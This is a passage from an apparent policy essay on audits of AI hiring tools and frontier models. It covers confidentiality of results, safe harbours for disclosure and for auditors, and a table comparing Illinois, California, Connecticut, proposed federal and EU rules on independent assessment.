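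Clients would probably respond by getting a first analysis outside the register. A law firm could hire a statistician for a confidential "readiness review", and the client would commission an official audit only if the review went well. Banning such reviews would be a mistake, because the law is meant to encourage employers to find and fix problems early. A compromise would be to require the official auditor to disclose whether it knew of earlier calculations on the same data.

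Frontier AI developers have a stronger claim to confidentiality, since some results could help criminals or competitors. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the licensing body, parts of it to others who need them, and a standard public statement to everyone else. The statement would give the overall result, what the evaluator examined and the limits of the work, so a developer could protect secrets without hiding the evaluation or its outcome.

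### Legal protection for honest disclosure

A safe harbour would reduce the legal risk of publishing an audit with poor results. For example, an employer that published promptly could have six months to fix the problem before anyone could use the ratio against it. In the earlier example, withholding a low ratio was cheaper unless the chance of the maximum fine was above 3.7 percent. Halving the legal risk would lower that threshold to 1.8 percent, so weaker enforcement would be enough to make publication worthwhile.

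The objection to this protection is that it would harm applicants. Those the tool had unfairly rejected would lose some of their best evidence, and an employer might publish a terrible ratio and keep using the tool while protected. A narrower version would protect only the published summary and let applicants use the underlying hiring records in court. New York City could not create even this narrower version on its own, because it has no power over how federal agencies and courts apply federal discrimination law.

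Other proposals protect companies that pass an assessment. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes Ball's plan, which would shield developers that chose to get certified from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused their models. The more legal protection a certificate provides, the more a developer gains from finding someone willing to issue it. A safe harbour for disclosure reduces this incentive if it applies equally to good and bad results.

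A third kind of rule protects assessors. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for good-faith auditors and safety researchers who follow established practices, with limits to ensure that someone is always liable for harm. The draft federal bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act was broader and, according to Kalkar and colleagues, would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That would let a verifier criticise a rich developer without fear of being sued, but it would also protect a verifier that was merely careless.

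### What the new laws require

| Law or code | Must a company have an assessment? | Who picks and pays? | What happens to the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | The developer picks and may pay | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | No | The company picks and may pay | The law does not require publication |
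| California AB 1405 | Only if another state law requires an audit | The client picks a registered auditor and may pay | The auditor gives the report to the client |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Typically the company, from up to five approved IVOs | The company can use it as evidence in civil cases |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes, every six months for very large developers | Typically the developer, from licensed IVOs | The IVO reports to the federal government |
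| EU code of practice | Yes for companies that sign the safety chapter, with exceptions | The developer picks | The developer reports to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary |

Illinois has the strongest law on publication. The developer must post the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, and must describe and justify any redactions as far as secrecy allows. The report has to cover the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and any material departures from the law's requirements. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

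The 30 days start when the developer receives the report. If a draft looked bad and the developer ended the contract before the auditor finished, the audit clause would not require the developer to tell anyone. The developer could then hire another auditor and publish the new report instead. Registering each audit at the start would close this gap.

Penalties in Illinois are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. New York State's legislature passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act, but NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that the requirement disappeared during months of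 negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

California's SB 813 became law, although AI Frontiers reports that it failed. The governor signed it on September 9, 2026, as chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). An earlier plan to protect certified developers in court did fail. Under that plan, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

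SB 813 gives California until January 2028 to write the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs). IVOs may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates" but cannot tie the fee to the result. Each year they must report to the state and its legislature on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence. These reports could show that an IVO had come to depend on one large client, but not what it had concluded about that client's models.

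Connecticut's programme is also voluntary. The state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. With so few IVOs to choose from, companies will have less opportunity to shop around, but each IVO may depend on a handful of customers.

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in the House of Representatives, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. It will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027. If a later Congress revives it, the power to override state audit laws will matter as much as the audits, because Illinois requires developers to publish the auditor's report.

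The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it helps a developer show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search and cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a developer some say over whether anyone qualifies.
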